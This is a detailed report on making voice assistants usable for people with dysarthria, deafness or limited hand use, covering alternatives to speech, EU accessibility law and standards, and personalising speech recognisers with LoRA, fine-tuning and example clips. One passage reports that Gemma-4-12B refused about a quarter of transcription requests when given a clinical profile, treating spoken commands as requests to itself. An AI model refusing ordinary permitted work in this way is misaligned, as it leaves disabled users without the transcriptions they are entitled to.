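| AAC output played aloud | Speaking | People who already use a speech-generating device | The assistant may not recognise the synthetic voice |
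| Captions | Hearing | Deaf and hard-of-hearing people who read | No use to people who can't see or read them |
| Braille | Hearing, and sight | Blind and deafblind braille readers | Needs a braille display and a way to connect it |
| Phone keypad | Speaking | Callers who can hear the menu | No use to deaf callers |
| Human operator | The automated system | Callers whom the system can't understand | Callers may still have to speak and hear |

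Jaddoh and colleagues found that interviewees with severe dysarthria often typed a command into a phone and played it to the assistant in a synthetic voice. Some were happy with this, but one had to learn which spellings would make the voice pronounce words in a way Alexa understood. The phone turns text into sound, and the assistant turns the sound back into text. If the phone could send the text directly, it would avoid errors from both conversions.

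A human operator is the usual last resort on the phone. W3C's 2026 draft on voice systems asks for an easy transfer instead of another number to call, and for a reserved digit, normally 0, that always reaches a person. It also warns that staff too often send callers back to the system that just failed them. Because operators communicate by speech, a caller who can't speak or hear needs text on the same call, or a relay service, in which a person or a program converts between text, sign and speech.

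### Commands made of sounds

Jaddoh and colleagues looked for something faster than typing for people who have some voice but little use of their hands. Their interviewees limited their requests to assistants to words they could say, so a person who could say "weather" but not "music" would ask only about the weather. Most found vowels easier than consonants. One could say "t" and "l" separately but struggled with "little".

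The researchers built a prototype that recognised five sounds and turned each into a text command for Google Assistant. An "ah" turned on the light, because the open mouth suggests "up" or "on". An "ee" fetched the news, an "oo" the weather, and humming played music. The "ng" at the end of "ring" made a call. They took vowels from the corners of the vowel chart, where the tongue is in its most extreme positions, so that the sounds would be distinct. They avoided vowels that glide from one sound into another, because people with dysarthria find them harder.

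After a pilot with one person, six people with dysarthria, three mild and three moderate, tried the system remotely. All six found the sounds easy and wanted to use the system again, though three had to repeat a sound because they made it too quietly for the system to detect. Some participants used a ready-made list of sounds and remembered all of it a day later. The others matched sounds to commands themselves, and the paper gives their recall as 40%. That is probably six of 15 pairings, since it can't be a share of three people if the two groups were equal. Those participants still preferred their own choices.

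This is thin evidence. The paper gives no recognition rates, and its intended users, who have moderate dysarthria and a physical disability, may be harder to recognise than the six participants. The prototype also had no wake word, so any "ah" in the room might switch on the light. Five sounds give five commands, and pairs of sounds give 25, but if the system recognises each sound 90% of the time, it recognises a pair only 81% of the time. That could be enough to control lights, set off an alarm or call for help, but not to dictate a message. Some interviewees could not use the system at all because they could not make any sound.

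### Own speech, a re-speaker or a touchscreen

*Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* provides the most direct comparison of methods. Researchers at Gallaudet University, a US university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, recruited 20 people who used spoken English every day or wanted to use speech with an assistant. Ten were deaf, eight hard of hearing and two deafblind. All but one used a hearing aid or cochlear implant, and the median age was 26.

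Each participant used an Echo Show, an Alexa speaker with a screen that captioned its replies. They controlled it in three ways, in varying order, and did ten tasks with each. In one condition, they spoke to it directly. In another, a researcher in a separate room watched them on video and repeated their commands to Alexa in clear English, simulating apps that re-speak a user's words.

In the third, participants used a tablet. A language model, GPT-4o, suggested up to eight opening verbs, such as "Set" or "Play", based on the person's earlier commands and the devices in the room. When the person tapped a verb, it suggested tasks such as "Set a timer", then details such as the timer's length. The tablet read the finished command aloud to Alexa. Participants could also type.

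| | Own speech | Human re-speaking | Touch with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean usability score, out of 100 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Standard deviation of that score | 15.9 | 22.6 | 20.8 |
| Mean user-friendliness rating, out of 7 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.15 |
| Likelihood to recommend, from −100 to 100 | −5 | −40 | −10 |
| Participants who found it easiest | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Time from starting a command to Alexa's response | 2 s | 5 s | 8–10 s |

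The usability score comes from the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. The differences in this score and in the ratings out of seven were not statistically significant.

Alexa recognised the participants' own speech better than the researchers had expected. It made no errors for ten people, got under 10% of the words wrong for five more and up to 31% for another three. For the last two it got every word wrong, and often didn't respond to the wake word. One participant had always resisted voice devices and was now thinking of buying one. Another said hearing colleagues had understood them at work, but Alexa could not. Commands are easier to recognise than free speech because fewer word sequences make sense, so the ten people without errors may still find dictation unreliable.

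Word error rate had a correlation of −0.51 with the usability score for participants' own speech, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. Some participants said they didn't want to rely on their voice every day even if it worked, and one worried that other people would come to expect it.

Participants disagreed most about re-speaking. Some loved its accuracy, but the pause left others unsure whether Alexa had heard them and whether to repeat the command. One suggested captions showing what the system had understood. With touch, people complained that suggestions were slow to appear, changed position between commands, and left out choices such as 75% brightness. Although touch had the highest average score, more than half of the participants rated it poorly as an alternative to speech. Many wanted a hands-free method for cooking or emergencies, and one said, "If I fall and I'm hurt,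 I want to be able to yell."

### What a null result from 20 people can show

The finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that own speech and re-speaking are equally good, because there were only 20 participants and their scores varied so much. The researchers saw no relationship between how a participant scored their own speech and how they scored re-speaking. If there is none, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 28 points (the square root of 15.9² + 22.6²), and the average difference has a standard error of about 6 (28 divided by the square root of 20). The 95% confidence interval for the average difference then runs from about 10 points in favour of own speech to 16 points in favour of re-speaking.

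With that much variation, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 18 points, and correcting for three comparisons would raise the difference needed. To show that two methods are equally good, researchers have to choose in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. For a gap of five points, that would take about 260 people.

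The spread of preferences is a more reliable finding, because a few people preferring each method is enough to show that no one method suits everybody. If a manufacturer had offered these 20 people only touch, the most popular method, 11 of them would have lost the one they found easiest. Every participant also used American Sign Language, and the study doesn't show what deaf people who avoid speech altogether would prefer.

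### Sign language

Most participants were very interested in an assistant that could understand signing. The Gallaudet paper cites an earlier experiment by Tran and colleagues, in which 23 deaf people signed commands to Alexa and a human interpreter, standing in for the software, voiced them. Signing had a mean usability score of 71.6. Tap to Alexa, a built-in feature with touchscreen tiles and a keyboard, scored 61.4, and ordinary smart-home apps scored 56.3.

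The Gallaudet researchers attribute their touch interface's higher score, 63.5 against 61.4 for Tap to Alexa, to the language model, but a two-point difference between separate groups of about 20 people could easily be chance. The 12-point gap between signing and the participants' own speech is less likely to be chance, at about two and a half standard errors, although the people and tasks differed. In another study, set in a kitchen, people with dirty hands strongly preferred signing to touch.

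A human interpreter is close to the best case, and real software would make mistakes. Tran and colleagues listed 117 signs that an assistant would need to know, and suggested a wake gesture based on how deaf people get one another's attention. An assistant that reads signs also needs a camera pointed at its user, and not everyone will want a camera in the kitchen.

### What the law requires

The European Accessibility Act (*Directive (EU) 2019/882*, 2019) covers products sold and services provided since 28 June 2025. A product that uses speech must offer alternatives to speech and vocal input to operate and control it. It must also offer alternatives to audible signals and biometric identification, give users enough time, and protect their privacy when they use accessibility features.

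The Act covers products including computers, smartphones, tablets, ticket machines, cash machines, e-readers, and equipment for phone calls or television. It also covers services including consumer banking, online shopping, phone and internet services, and parts of passenger transport. The Act covers Siri on an iPhone because it covers the phone and its operating system. It probably doesn't cover smart speakers. Its category of general-purpose computers excludes specialised computers built into consumer electronics, and it counts communications equipment only if people are likely to use it mainly for communication, whereas most people buy a smart speaker for music and timers.

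For services, the detailed duties mostly concern websites, apps and information. Where they leave a gap, a more general rule applies, and this is the rule that best fits an automated phone line. If a service requires vocal input, it must also offer at least one way to use it without vocal input. Vocal input includes whistles and clicks, so a company could not offer commands like Jaddoh's as its only alternative to speech.

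The Act sets goals, and a European standard, EN 301 549, turns them into testable requirements. According to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026), version 4.1.1 came out on 2 September 2026 and takes legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which the authority expects on 16 December. Until then, the 2021 version remains in force. A company that follows the cited standard is presumed to comply with the law, but it may comply in another way. The European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* lists Canada, Australia and Kenya among the countries that have used earlier versions. The Canadian standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *CAN/ASC* (2024), reproduces the 2021 text unchanged.

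*Draft EN 301 549 V4.1.0* (November 2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, goes further than the Act in its requirements for phone lines. Callers must be able to get the information and carry out the tasks on an automated line without hearing or speaking. Any system for two-way voice conversation must also carry real-time text, which reaches the other side as the user types it. A note clarifies that this applies even when one side is a machine, so an AI phone agent that can only listen and talk would not conform. Users must also be able to switch on an accessibility feature without the ability it replaces, so a text mode that starts only with a spoken command would fail.

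Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026, the Danish authority was monitoring 86 websites, 16 products and 26 companies, according to the minutes of W3C's *Nordic Accessibility Community Group meeting* (2026). It was relying on dialogue, with no active enforcement until harmonised standards were in place. It would not challenge companies that claimed an undue burden or ask them for documentation. The minutes also record a 2026 monitoring plan that includes banks.

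The United States has older but narrower rules. W3C cites Section 255 of the Telecommunications Act, under which equipment should be operable by people who cannot speak. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act sets accessibility standards for technology that federal agencies buy or use. Neither is aimed at a shop's voice agent or a home smart speaker.

### Hard cases

A smart speaker with no screen gives a deaf owner nothing to read. The manufacturer can let the owner type requests and read captioned replies on a phone, but this offers the same functions only if the phone app accepts every request that the speaker accepts. A light on the speaker can show that it is listening or that a timer has finished. A deafblind owner can't use the light or the captions but can use a phone connected to a braille display. Using a phone is still slower for someone who is cooking, so for now a screenless speaker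 can't serve deaf people fully as well as hearing people, and shops should tell deaf customers this before they buy one.

A bank's website doesn't make its service accessible if customers still have to phone for some tasks. For example, they may be able to make payments online but have to call about a blocked card. A keypad menu works for customers who can hear but not speak, and real-time text works for those who can do neither. Customers should be able to reach a person through either one.

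Systems that identify people by voice need an alternative for those who can't speak. The draft standard says that a biological characteristic must not be the only means of identification, but the notes from W3C's *Workshop, 5.3 Biometrics in the EN 301 549 standard, 2026-03-18* (2026) point out that a company could read this as allowing two biometric methods. A bank could then offer a choice of voice or face recognition, and a caller who can't speak could use neither on an ordinary phone call. The Act itself requires an alternative to biometrics, such as a PIN entered on the keypad.

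Alexa didn't respond when the Gallaudet researchers' tablet said "Alexa" in a synthetic voice, so they played a recording of a human saying the word, then used the synthetic voice for the rest, which Alexa understood. For an AAC user, the same workaround means asking someone else to record the word, and a new device may need a new recording. A button would remove the problem for people who can press one. For others, the manufacturer could let the owner register a particular AAC device, or let that device start the conversation over the home network. W3C's draft suggests customisable wake phrases, which help only if the detector accepts synthetic voices.

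Some people can neither speak clearly nor type, perhaps because of cerebral palsy or advanced ALS. The draft standard requires one mode that needs no voice and, separately, features for people who can't use their hands. A product could meet the first requirement with a touchscreen and the second with voice control, and still exclude someone who can use neither. According to a note in the draft, the solution for someone with several needs depends on their combination, but this gives a tester little to check.

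Many such people use a switch, a single button that they press with whatever they can move, while software highlights the options in turn. If the highlight moves once a second, picking a letter from a grid of five rows and six columns takes about 6.5 seconds on average, so spelling "turn off the bedroom light" takes almost three minutes. With a tablet like the Gallaudet one, which shows eight suggestions at a time, the same command would need about three choices. At an average of 4.5 seconds per choice, plus two seconds each time for the language model to respond, it would take about 20 seconds. So although most of the Gallaudet participants thought the interface a poor substitute for speech, it could be a great improvement for a switch user. Its options would have to stay in place, though, because a switch user has to anticipate where the highlight will land.

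Jaddoh and colleagues also cite a system that detects a single vowel and uses it as a switch. A person can then operate the whole grid with one sound that the system can tell from background noise, instead of needing five that it can tell from one another.

### Whether alternatives excuse poor recognition

Disabled people have reason to fear that companies will use text input as an excuse not to improve speech recognition. A company whose recogniser works badly for people with severe dysarthria can tell them to type and spend its money elsewhere. The law does little to prevent this. The Act requires alternatives to speech but sets no standard for how well speech recognition must work, so a company could comply fully even if its recogniser got half of a customer's words wrong.

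The Gallaudet researchers expected re-speaking to be a necessary interim step for deaf speakers. But even a trained human re-speaker caused delays and confusion, so they concluded that assistants need to understand deaf speech directly and that people also need touch, typing and signing.

Speech is also an alternative for people who can't use their hands, and the draft standard lists it as one. For a woman with cerebral palsy who can't work a touchscreen, the recogniser has to pass the same five tests as any other alternative, and it fails them if it gets most of her requests wrong.

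Adding text input to a cascaded system mostly means letting typed text skip speech recognition, while improving recognition takes recordings, training and testing. The effort of adding text input is therefore a weak reason to choose between the two. A company that does both can also learn from its users' behaviour. People who type from the start may simply prefer it, but if they switch to typing after two failed attempts at speech, the company should count those attempts as recognition failures.

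## Models adapted to one person's speech

Developers can reduce recognition failures by improving a speaker-independent model, which is meant to work for everyone without individual set-up, or by building a user-adapted model for a person whose speech the system repeatedly misrecognizes. They make a user-adapted model by training a speaker-independent one further on that person's recordings or by giving it some of those recordings as examples.

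A cruder way to fit a system to one person is to limit it to a few sounds or phrases, as Jaddoh and colleagues did with their five sounds. Apple's Vocal Shortcuts, introduced with iOS 18 in 2024, lets an iPhone owner record a phrase or sound and attach an action to it. A small vocabulary needs few recordings and can work with very unclear speech. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) cites work from 2007 in which such systems did better than speaker-independent recognition for people with severe dysarthria. But a system limited to a few phrases can't take dictation. A user-adapted model accepts any sentence, but the user has to spend more time recording.

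### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

To fine-tune a recogniser, a developer needs recordings of the speaker and a correct transcript of each one. The model transcribes a recording, and the training software measures how far the result is from the correct text. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct text more likely. It usually goes through all the recordings several times.

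Full fine-tuning can change every parameter of a model, so each user needs a complete copy. A copy of Whisper large-v3, which has about 1.54 billion parameters, takes up 3.1 gigabytes (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, 2026, *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR*). Full fine-tuning on few recordings also risks overfitting, in which the model memorizes those recordings and does no better on new sentences.

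Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on, an adapter. Most of the parameters in a model like Whisper belong to large grids of numbers, or matrices. If W is one of these, LoRA replaces it with:

W + BA

B and A are two much smaller matrices, and only they change during training. The matrices that Muller and colleagues adapted in Whisper have 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or about 1.6 million numbers each. B has 1,280 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 1,280 columns, so the pair has 40,960 numbers, one-fortieth as many. The 16 is the rank. Software usually multiplies BA by a fixed factor, in this case 2. Across 384 matrices, the pairs have 15.7 million trainable numbers, about 1% of the model, and fit in a 63-megabyte file. A company with a million adapted users would have to store 63 terabytes of adapters instead of 3,100 terabytes of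 models.

BA is as large as W, but it can change W in only 16 independent ways. This limit reduces overfitting but also leaves the model less capacity to learn speech very unlike its original training data.

Adapting a model to one voice can damage its other abilities. Muller and colleagues describe a test of Voxtral-Mini, a model that takes speech as input and follows instructions. After LoRA training on patients' speech, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 52.7% to 8.6%. That loss would not matter in a dictation tool, but an assistant would be useless if it could no longer act on the words it recognized.

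### Examples and descriptions instead of training

Another method adapts to a new user without changing the model. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a few recordings of the speaker, each with its correct transcript, just before the recording to be transcribed. They started from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained it to use such examples, with recordings from many people with dysarthria. Some of these recordings came from Project Euphonia, Google's collection of impaired speech. None of the test speakers had contributed to the training.

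Without example clips, the trained model had a word error rate (WER) of 16.3% on Euphonia's test recordings. Five clips of the same speaker cut it to 11.3%, and 19 clips cut it to 9.5%. Five clips of a different speaker raised it to 18.8%, so the model was using something specific to the speaker's recordings. Some of that may have been the microphone and the room, which clips from one person probably share.

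Agarwal and colleagues also tried to choose the best five clips. Picking clips with varied content, or those that were hardest for the model, worked about as well as picking at random. Clips whose wording resembled the sentence to be transcribed cut WER to 9.9%, but choosing them required knowing the sentence in advance.

The method works less well for people with the least intelligible speech. Even with 19 examples, the word error rate was 26.7% for speakers with severe dysarthria, compared with 11.2% for moderate and 4.2% for mild. On a smaller set of recordings from earlier research, training a separate model for each user gave an error rate of 11.3%, compared with 13.9% for the example-based method and 17.5% for a speaker-independent model.

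Moure and colleagues tested whether ten audio language models could adapt to a person's speech using a written description instead of sample recordings. With each of 11,218 recordings to be transcribed, they gave the model the speaker's diagnosis or a fuller profile with clinicians' ratings of the person's articulation and voice. None of the models made meaningful use of the information. Four ignored it, five did worse, and one improved only because the longer prompt made clear that it should transcribe. When the researchers gave two of the models another person's profile, it had much the same effect as the right one.

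Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings when given a clinical profile, compared with 2.4% without one. It refused 52% of the short commands meant for a digital assistant because it treated them as requests to itself. Other models repeated words after the profile mentioned repetitions.

Further training removed the harm but brought little benefit. After LoRA training on speech from several hundred people, one model's WER with a profile was within a tenth of a point of its WER without one, and a wrong profile worked as well as a right one. Profiles lowered WER by about 12 points on recordings that the model otherwise got badly wrong, but raised it slightly on easy ones. No system can yet tell hard recordings from easy ones without the correct transcript, so manufacturers currently have no accuracy-based reason to ask users for a diagnosis.

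### A German speaker and a Portuguese speaker

*Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) studies a German speaker whose severe dysarthria results from a viral brain disease. The speaker recorded 92 hours of fairy tales at home, taking long breaks because reading aloud took so much effort. On a held-out hour of this reading, unadapted Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 128.4%, meaning it made more errors than there were words. Full fine-tuning on 1.4 hours of recordings cut the rate to 15.8%. Further recordings helped much less, lowering it to 10.7% with 22.5 hours and 9.7% with the full 98.6 hours.

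With the same recordings, LoRA had error rates 15 to 39% higher than full fine-tuning. Huber and colleagues suggest that the speech was too different from Whisper's training data for such a small adapter to learn.

The team then put an adapted model into a phone app with a single large microphone button. The speaker used it in everyday life and could correct the transcripts, which the app sent back to the server with the audio. These corrected recordings are a better test of usefulness than fairy tales, and the results on them were much worse.

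| Training recordings | WER on read fairy tales | WER on everyday recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |

After 1.4 hours of training recordings, the recogniser looked nearly usable on test sentences but still got more than a third of the words wrong in the speaker's everyday speech. The test sentences came from fairy tales, as did the training sentences, so the test text resembled what the model was trained on. People also read differently from the way they talk. Readers don't have to search for words, and someone reading at home can stop when tired. After about 90 hours of reading, the WER on everyday recordings fell to 7.8%, lower than on the fairy tales. That figure may be too low, because the speaker checked transcripts produced by a model trained on the same fairy tales, and any mistake the speaker missed would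 count as correct.

Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, adapted Whisper to his own speech. For almost 21 years, he and Fernando Lobo had wanted a recogniser for his speech. Condado wrote 765 sentences in European Portuguese and recorded 3 hours and 22 minutes of himself reading them into a webcam microphone in his office. He then trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer, without sending any recordings to a company.

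| Version of Whisper | WER before | WER after | Letters wrong before | Letters wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 49.2% | 17.0% | 26.0% | 7.3% |
| Large-v3 | 30.4% | 12.4% | 15.6% | 5.4% |

The test was stricter than Huber's fairy-tale test because Lobo wrote the 100 test sentences without seeing the training ones, and Condado recorded them on a different day. Only about one letter in twenty was wrong, so many of the wrong words must have been close to the right ones, and in such cases a person can often guess the right word from context.

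Condado read his test sentences aloud in a quiet office, and the model did noticeably worse in noisy places, though the paper gives no figures. Condado and Lobo cite earlier research in which both adapted and unadapted recognisers made more errors in conversation, but fewer when their training included conversation. Their app, AVoz, could collect recordings of conversation as Condado uses it, and he plans to correct the transcripts later and train on them.

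### How many minutes, and what one speaker can settle

In 2026, two other teams each adapted Whisper to a single speaker, using far less speech. Muller and colleagues recorded a Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke. *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (Giaimis, Katkov and colleagues, 2026) used 22 minutes of speech from an Italian woman with a voice disorder.

| Study | Speech recorded for training | WER before | WER after LoRA | WER after full fine-tuning |
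|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condado and Lobo | 3.4 hours | 30.4% | 12.4% | Not tried |
| Muller and colleagues | 33 minutes | 49.5% | 29.2% | 27.6% |
| Giaimis and colleagues | 22 minutes | 12.2% | 10.4% | Not tried |

Full fine-tuning did better in both studies that compared the two methods, Huber's and Muller's. Muller and colleagues closed the gap in WER by extending LoRA to more of Whisper's layers, which increased the adapter's size to 115 megabytes. None of the six LoRA variants they tried did reliably better than the original.

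The benefit of adaptation depends on which part of the model is adapted. Whisper has an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the text. When Muller and colleagues applied LoRA to the decoder alone, the word error rate stayed at 44.8%, but applying it to the encoder as well lowered the rate to 29.5%. Giaimis and colleagues found that an adapter on the decoder alone made recognition worse than no adapter in three of the four sizes of Whisper they tested. These results suggest that the errors begin in how the model processes the sound, and that training it to predict words better from context won't fix them.

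Muller and colleagues also measured how recording more speech reduces errors. Five minutes cut their speaker's WER from 49.5% to 41.6%, ten minutes to 36.9%, and thirty minutes to 30.0%. Five minutes is a manageable amount to record, but it gave this man less than half of the improvement that thirty minutes did, and even after thirty minutes his recogniser still got nearly a third of the words wrong.

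Short recordings of Giaimis's speaker remained difficult to recognize, while medium-length ones improved most. Only 21 recordings were short, but the difficulty matters because people speak to smart speakers in short utterances.

Adaptation can also make a recogniser worse. Muller and colleagues tried LoRA on NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet, two of the best open recognisers. Parakeet's share of wrong letters rose from 51% to 69%, and Canary got stuck repeating phrases. The researchers had not tuned LoRA for either model, and they suspect that both had learned too little Hungarian to withstand the adaptation.

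None of these papers shows what a new user should expect. Giaimis's speaker started with a WER of 12.2%, about where Condado finished. The speakers also differ in language, disability and the length of their recordings, so it is unclear which differences explain which results. Muller and colleagues trained each version three times and Huber and colleagues calculated confidence intervals, but these measure how results vary with the random start of training or the choice of test sentences, and results could vary far more between people.

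*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021), an older study with many more speakers than these, used Euphonia recordings to train a model for each of 195 people. Its target for home-automation commands was a WER of 15%, at which Google Assistant carried out about 80% of them. With three to four minutes of speech, 63% of the models reached the target, and with 18 to 20 minutes, 79% did. Most people therefore needed much less than Condado's three hours of speech to use these commands, but about a fifth missed this modest target even after 20 minutes. The recognisers were older and weaker than Whisper, and the speakers read short commands from prompts.

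The best evidence on how many recordings are needed to adapt a model to a deaf speaker comes from *An Analysis of Personalized Speech Recognition System Development* (2023), which studied four Japanese speakers and found that about 1,000 utterances was the most efficient amount. Training on a person's own recordings worked far better than training on synthetic speech or other people's recordings.

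### Learning from many atypical voices

Recording would be less of a burden if the general model were already trained on dysarthric speech. *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (2024) added such speech to the training data of a production-level recogniser. This improved recognition for people with speech disorders, with no effort on their part, and did not make it worse for typical speakers.

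The main obstacle is a shortage of recordings. From 2008 to 2023, the largest suitable public collection in English had 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has collected many times more. Zheng and colleagues report that the project's 2025 challenge used part of a collection of about 415 hours from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or the effects of a stroke. Competitors trained their models on recordings of 369 of these people. The final ranking was based on recordings of 50 others, using only sentences that did not occur in the training data.

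Twelve of the 22 teams beat the baseline, an unadapted Whisper large-v2, and the winner's WER of 8.1% was less than half the baseline's. The winning team fully fine-tuned Parakeet, the model family that LoRA made worse for Muller's speaker. It also cut long recordings into sentences and averaged several saved versions of the model. General progress in speech recognition had helped these speakers much less. Without adaptation, the newer Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.8%, higher than large-v2's.

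The winning figure mostly reflects the speech of people with Parkinson's disease. The project was recruiting only them when it made most of these recordings, and they supplied about three-quarters of the speech. The final test included too few speakers with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke for separate results. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that clinicians gave most of the project's recordings the mildest rating for loss of intelligibility.

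Error rates also varied widely between speakers. Among speakers with Parkinson's disease, the winner's mean WER per speaker was 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Since WER cannot fall below zero, a few people must have had rates far above the mean.

Training on many speakers therefore works well for people with mild or moderate impairments but less well for people with severe ones. On the Euphonia test set that Agarwal and colleagues used, the best speaker-independent model had a WER of 7.3% for mild dysarthria, 19.6% for moderate and 31.3% for severe. Using a separate model for each user still cut the overall WER by about a third. Euphonia's recordings are all in North American English, including speech from Puerto Rico, so they do little for a Portuguese speaker.

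The two routes can be combined. Agarwal's model learned from a large collection of other people's recordings before it used five clips from a new speaker. Without that training, Gemini's error rate fell only from 35.8% to 31.7% with the same five clips.

### Tools that people can use

Google's Relate, the app that estimates each user's likely accuracy, grew out of Project Euphonia. Google began testing it on Android phones in 2021. It transcribes the user's speech, repeats it in a clear synthetic voice and passes commands to Google Assistant. Voiceitt, an Israeli company, offers a comparable app that also learns from the user's recordings. On the iPhone, Apple's Listen for Atypical Speech setting, introduced alongside Vocal Shortcuts, is meant to widen the range of speech the phone recognises.

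Project Euphonia now also has an open-source toolkit, with a mobile app for recording phrases and code for fine-tuning an open model. Condado and Lobo wrote in 2026 that it is more for developers than for the people who will use the resulting model, and that by default it trains and transcribes on Google's cloud services.

Condado's AVoz and the app that Huber and colleagues built are re-speaking apps. The user talks, the adapted recogniser produces text, and the phone reads it aloud. Users start and end each recording with a button, so neither app needs a wake word or software to detect when the user has stopped speaking. Huber's app lets its user tap the button, hold it down or mix the two, because they have limited control of their hands. With AVoz, the synthetic voice starts an average of 1.85 seconds after Condado stops speaking, when his phone and computer are on the same network. He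 uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to a collaborator who can't follow his speech.

### Who should do the adapting

Condado and Lobo want disabled people to be able to train their own speech recognisers. They borrow a contrast from Seymour Papert, a pioneer of computers in education, between a computer that programs the child and a child who programs the computer. They argue that a general recogniser in effect programs its users by forcing them to slow down and repeat themselves, while someone who trains their own recogniser is in charge of it. Bernard Muller, another disabled researcher, who works through an eye-gaze interface, has also led a study of this kind.

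Their argument holds only if a personal model stays worth having and the user can make the recordings, can do so without giving up control of private information, and has the skill and equipment for training. All of this is true for Condado, but any one of these conditions may fail for other people.

A personal model helps while it matches the person's speech, and some people's speech changes fast. Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues (2022), in *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance*, studied four people with ALS. Models trained on their early recordings made more errors as their speech got worse. One person went from moderate impairment to almost no articulate speech in under five months. For that person, the early personal model was nearly as bad as an unadapted one, and a model trained on about 1,200 other people with impaired speech did slightly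 better.

Updating a model with recordings from the latest, most impaired stage cut WER on late speech by 14 to 32 points for one person and by 10 to 15 for another, compared with a model trained only on early speech. Both models were trained on the same number of phrases, but half of the updated model's phrases came from the late stage. Recording more phrases early on did not help, so a person with ALS has to record again when speaking has become hardest. Tomanek and colleagues had enough late recordings from only two people to test this, but the result makes sense because the early recordings no longer match the person's voice.

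Early recordings are valuable for *voice banking*, which *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025) defines as recording one's own speech to create a personal synthetic voice for later. Someone newly diagnosed with ALS might record at once for the synthetic voice they will need in two years, and put off most of the recording for a recogniser until the one they use starts to fail.

Making the recordings is tiring even when a person's speech is stable, and a model tends to need more of them when the speech is less clear. The company decides how many to ask for. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024) reports that researchers collecting speech for Google cut the number of phrases per person from 1,500 to 300, after earlier work had shown that 20 minutes of speech could be enough for home automation and talking to caregivers. They also dropped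 phrases that were hard to pronounce or that focused on physical mobility. A product could ask for only five sentences at set-up, use them as examples straight away, and fine-tune later on transcripts that the user has corrected. Corrections take effort too, especially for someone who types slowly, so the user should be free to skip them.

Recordings of impaired speech can reveal a health condition. Condado and Lobo point out that EU data protection law has stricter rules for health data, and that voice recordings can also identify a person. Even switching on a setting for people with speech impairments suggests to the manufacturer that the user has one. Using the feature wouldn't reveal this if manufacturers invited all phone owners to train their phones on their own voices. Manufacturers also wouldn't need to ask for a diagnosis, since diagnoses did not help the models that Moure and colleagues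 tested. Moure and colleagues argue that clinical information should be optional and under the user's control, never a condition of access, partly because a language model that identifies someone as disabled may then interpret their words differently.

Consent to be recorded can allow very different uses of the recordings. Huber's speaker signed a form approving research use, and the team published the recordings. Muller's participant agreed to research but not to redistribution, so other researchers can't check the results on the same speech. The Speech Accessibility Project shares its recordings with applicants who get the university's approval and sign a data use agreement. A customer is in a weaker position than any of these volunteers, because refusing may leave them with a phone that doesn't recognize their speech. A company should therefore provide the adaptation without requiring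 the customer to donate recordings to its general model. An app that records everyday conversations may also record other people who haven't consented.

Keeping the recordings at home solves part of this. Condado trained his model on his own computer, and AVoz sends his speech there over an encrypted connection. Huber's app runs the large model on a cloud server because a phone would be too slow, so the app needs an internet connection and somebody else handles the speech. Smaller models can adapt on the phone itself. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021) simulated this for 100 speakers, using 50 home-automation phrases from each. But the smaller Whisper model Condado adapted made over a third more errors than the large one, so a person may have to choose between privacy and accuracy.

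The case for adapting a model yourself is weakest on skill and money. Condado has a doctorate and had a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. He and Lobo have published their code and a step-by-step protocol, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that someone without their expertise can follow it.

Most of the work should therefore fall to manufacturers. They can collect atypical speech on a scale that no individual can, so fewer people have to record anything, and they can keep the remaining recordings short. They should still offer personal models to people for whom general models don't work, even though Alsayegh and Masood treat any need for a user's own recordings as a departure from universal access. In the 21 years that Condado and Lobo waited, no company supplied a recogniser that worked for him.

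The user should own the recordings and the corrected transcripts, no matter who trains the adapter. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so it becomes useless when the manufacturer replaces that model or drops the product. A user who has the recordings can train a new adapter, or take them to a competitor, without reading 300 phrases again.

### Whose voice the listener hears

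Condado has often used synthetic speech, but he prefers his own voice. With AVoz, a re-speaking app, people hear him first and the synthetic version straight afterwards. He and Lobo hope that listeners will gradually learn to follow his speech this way, as Lobo did over years of conversation, and eventually stop needing the app. Huber's speaker reported speaking more often, with an app to fall back on if people didn't understand.

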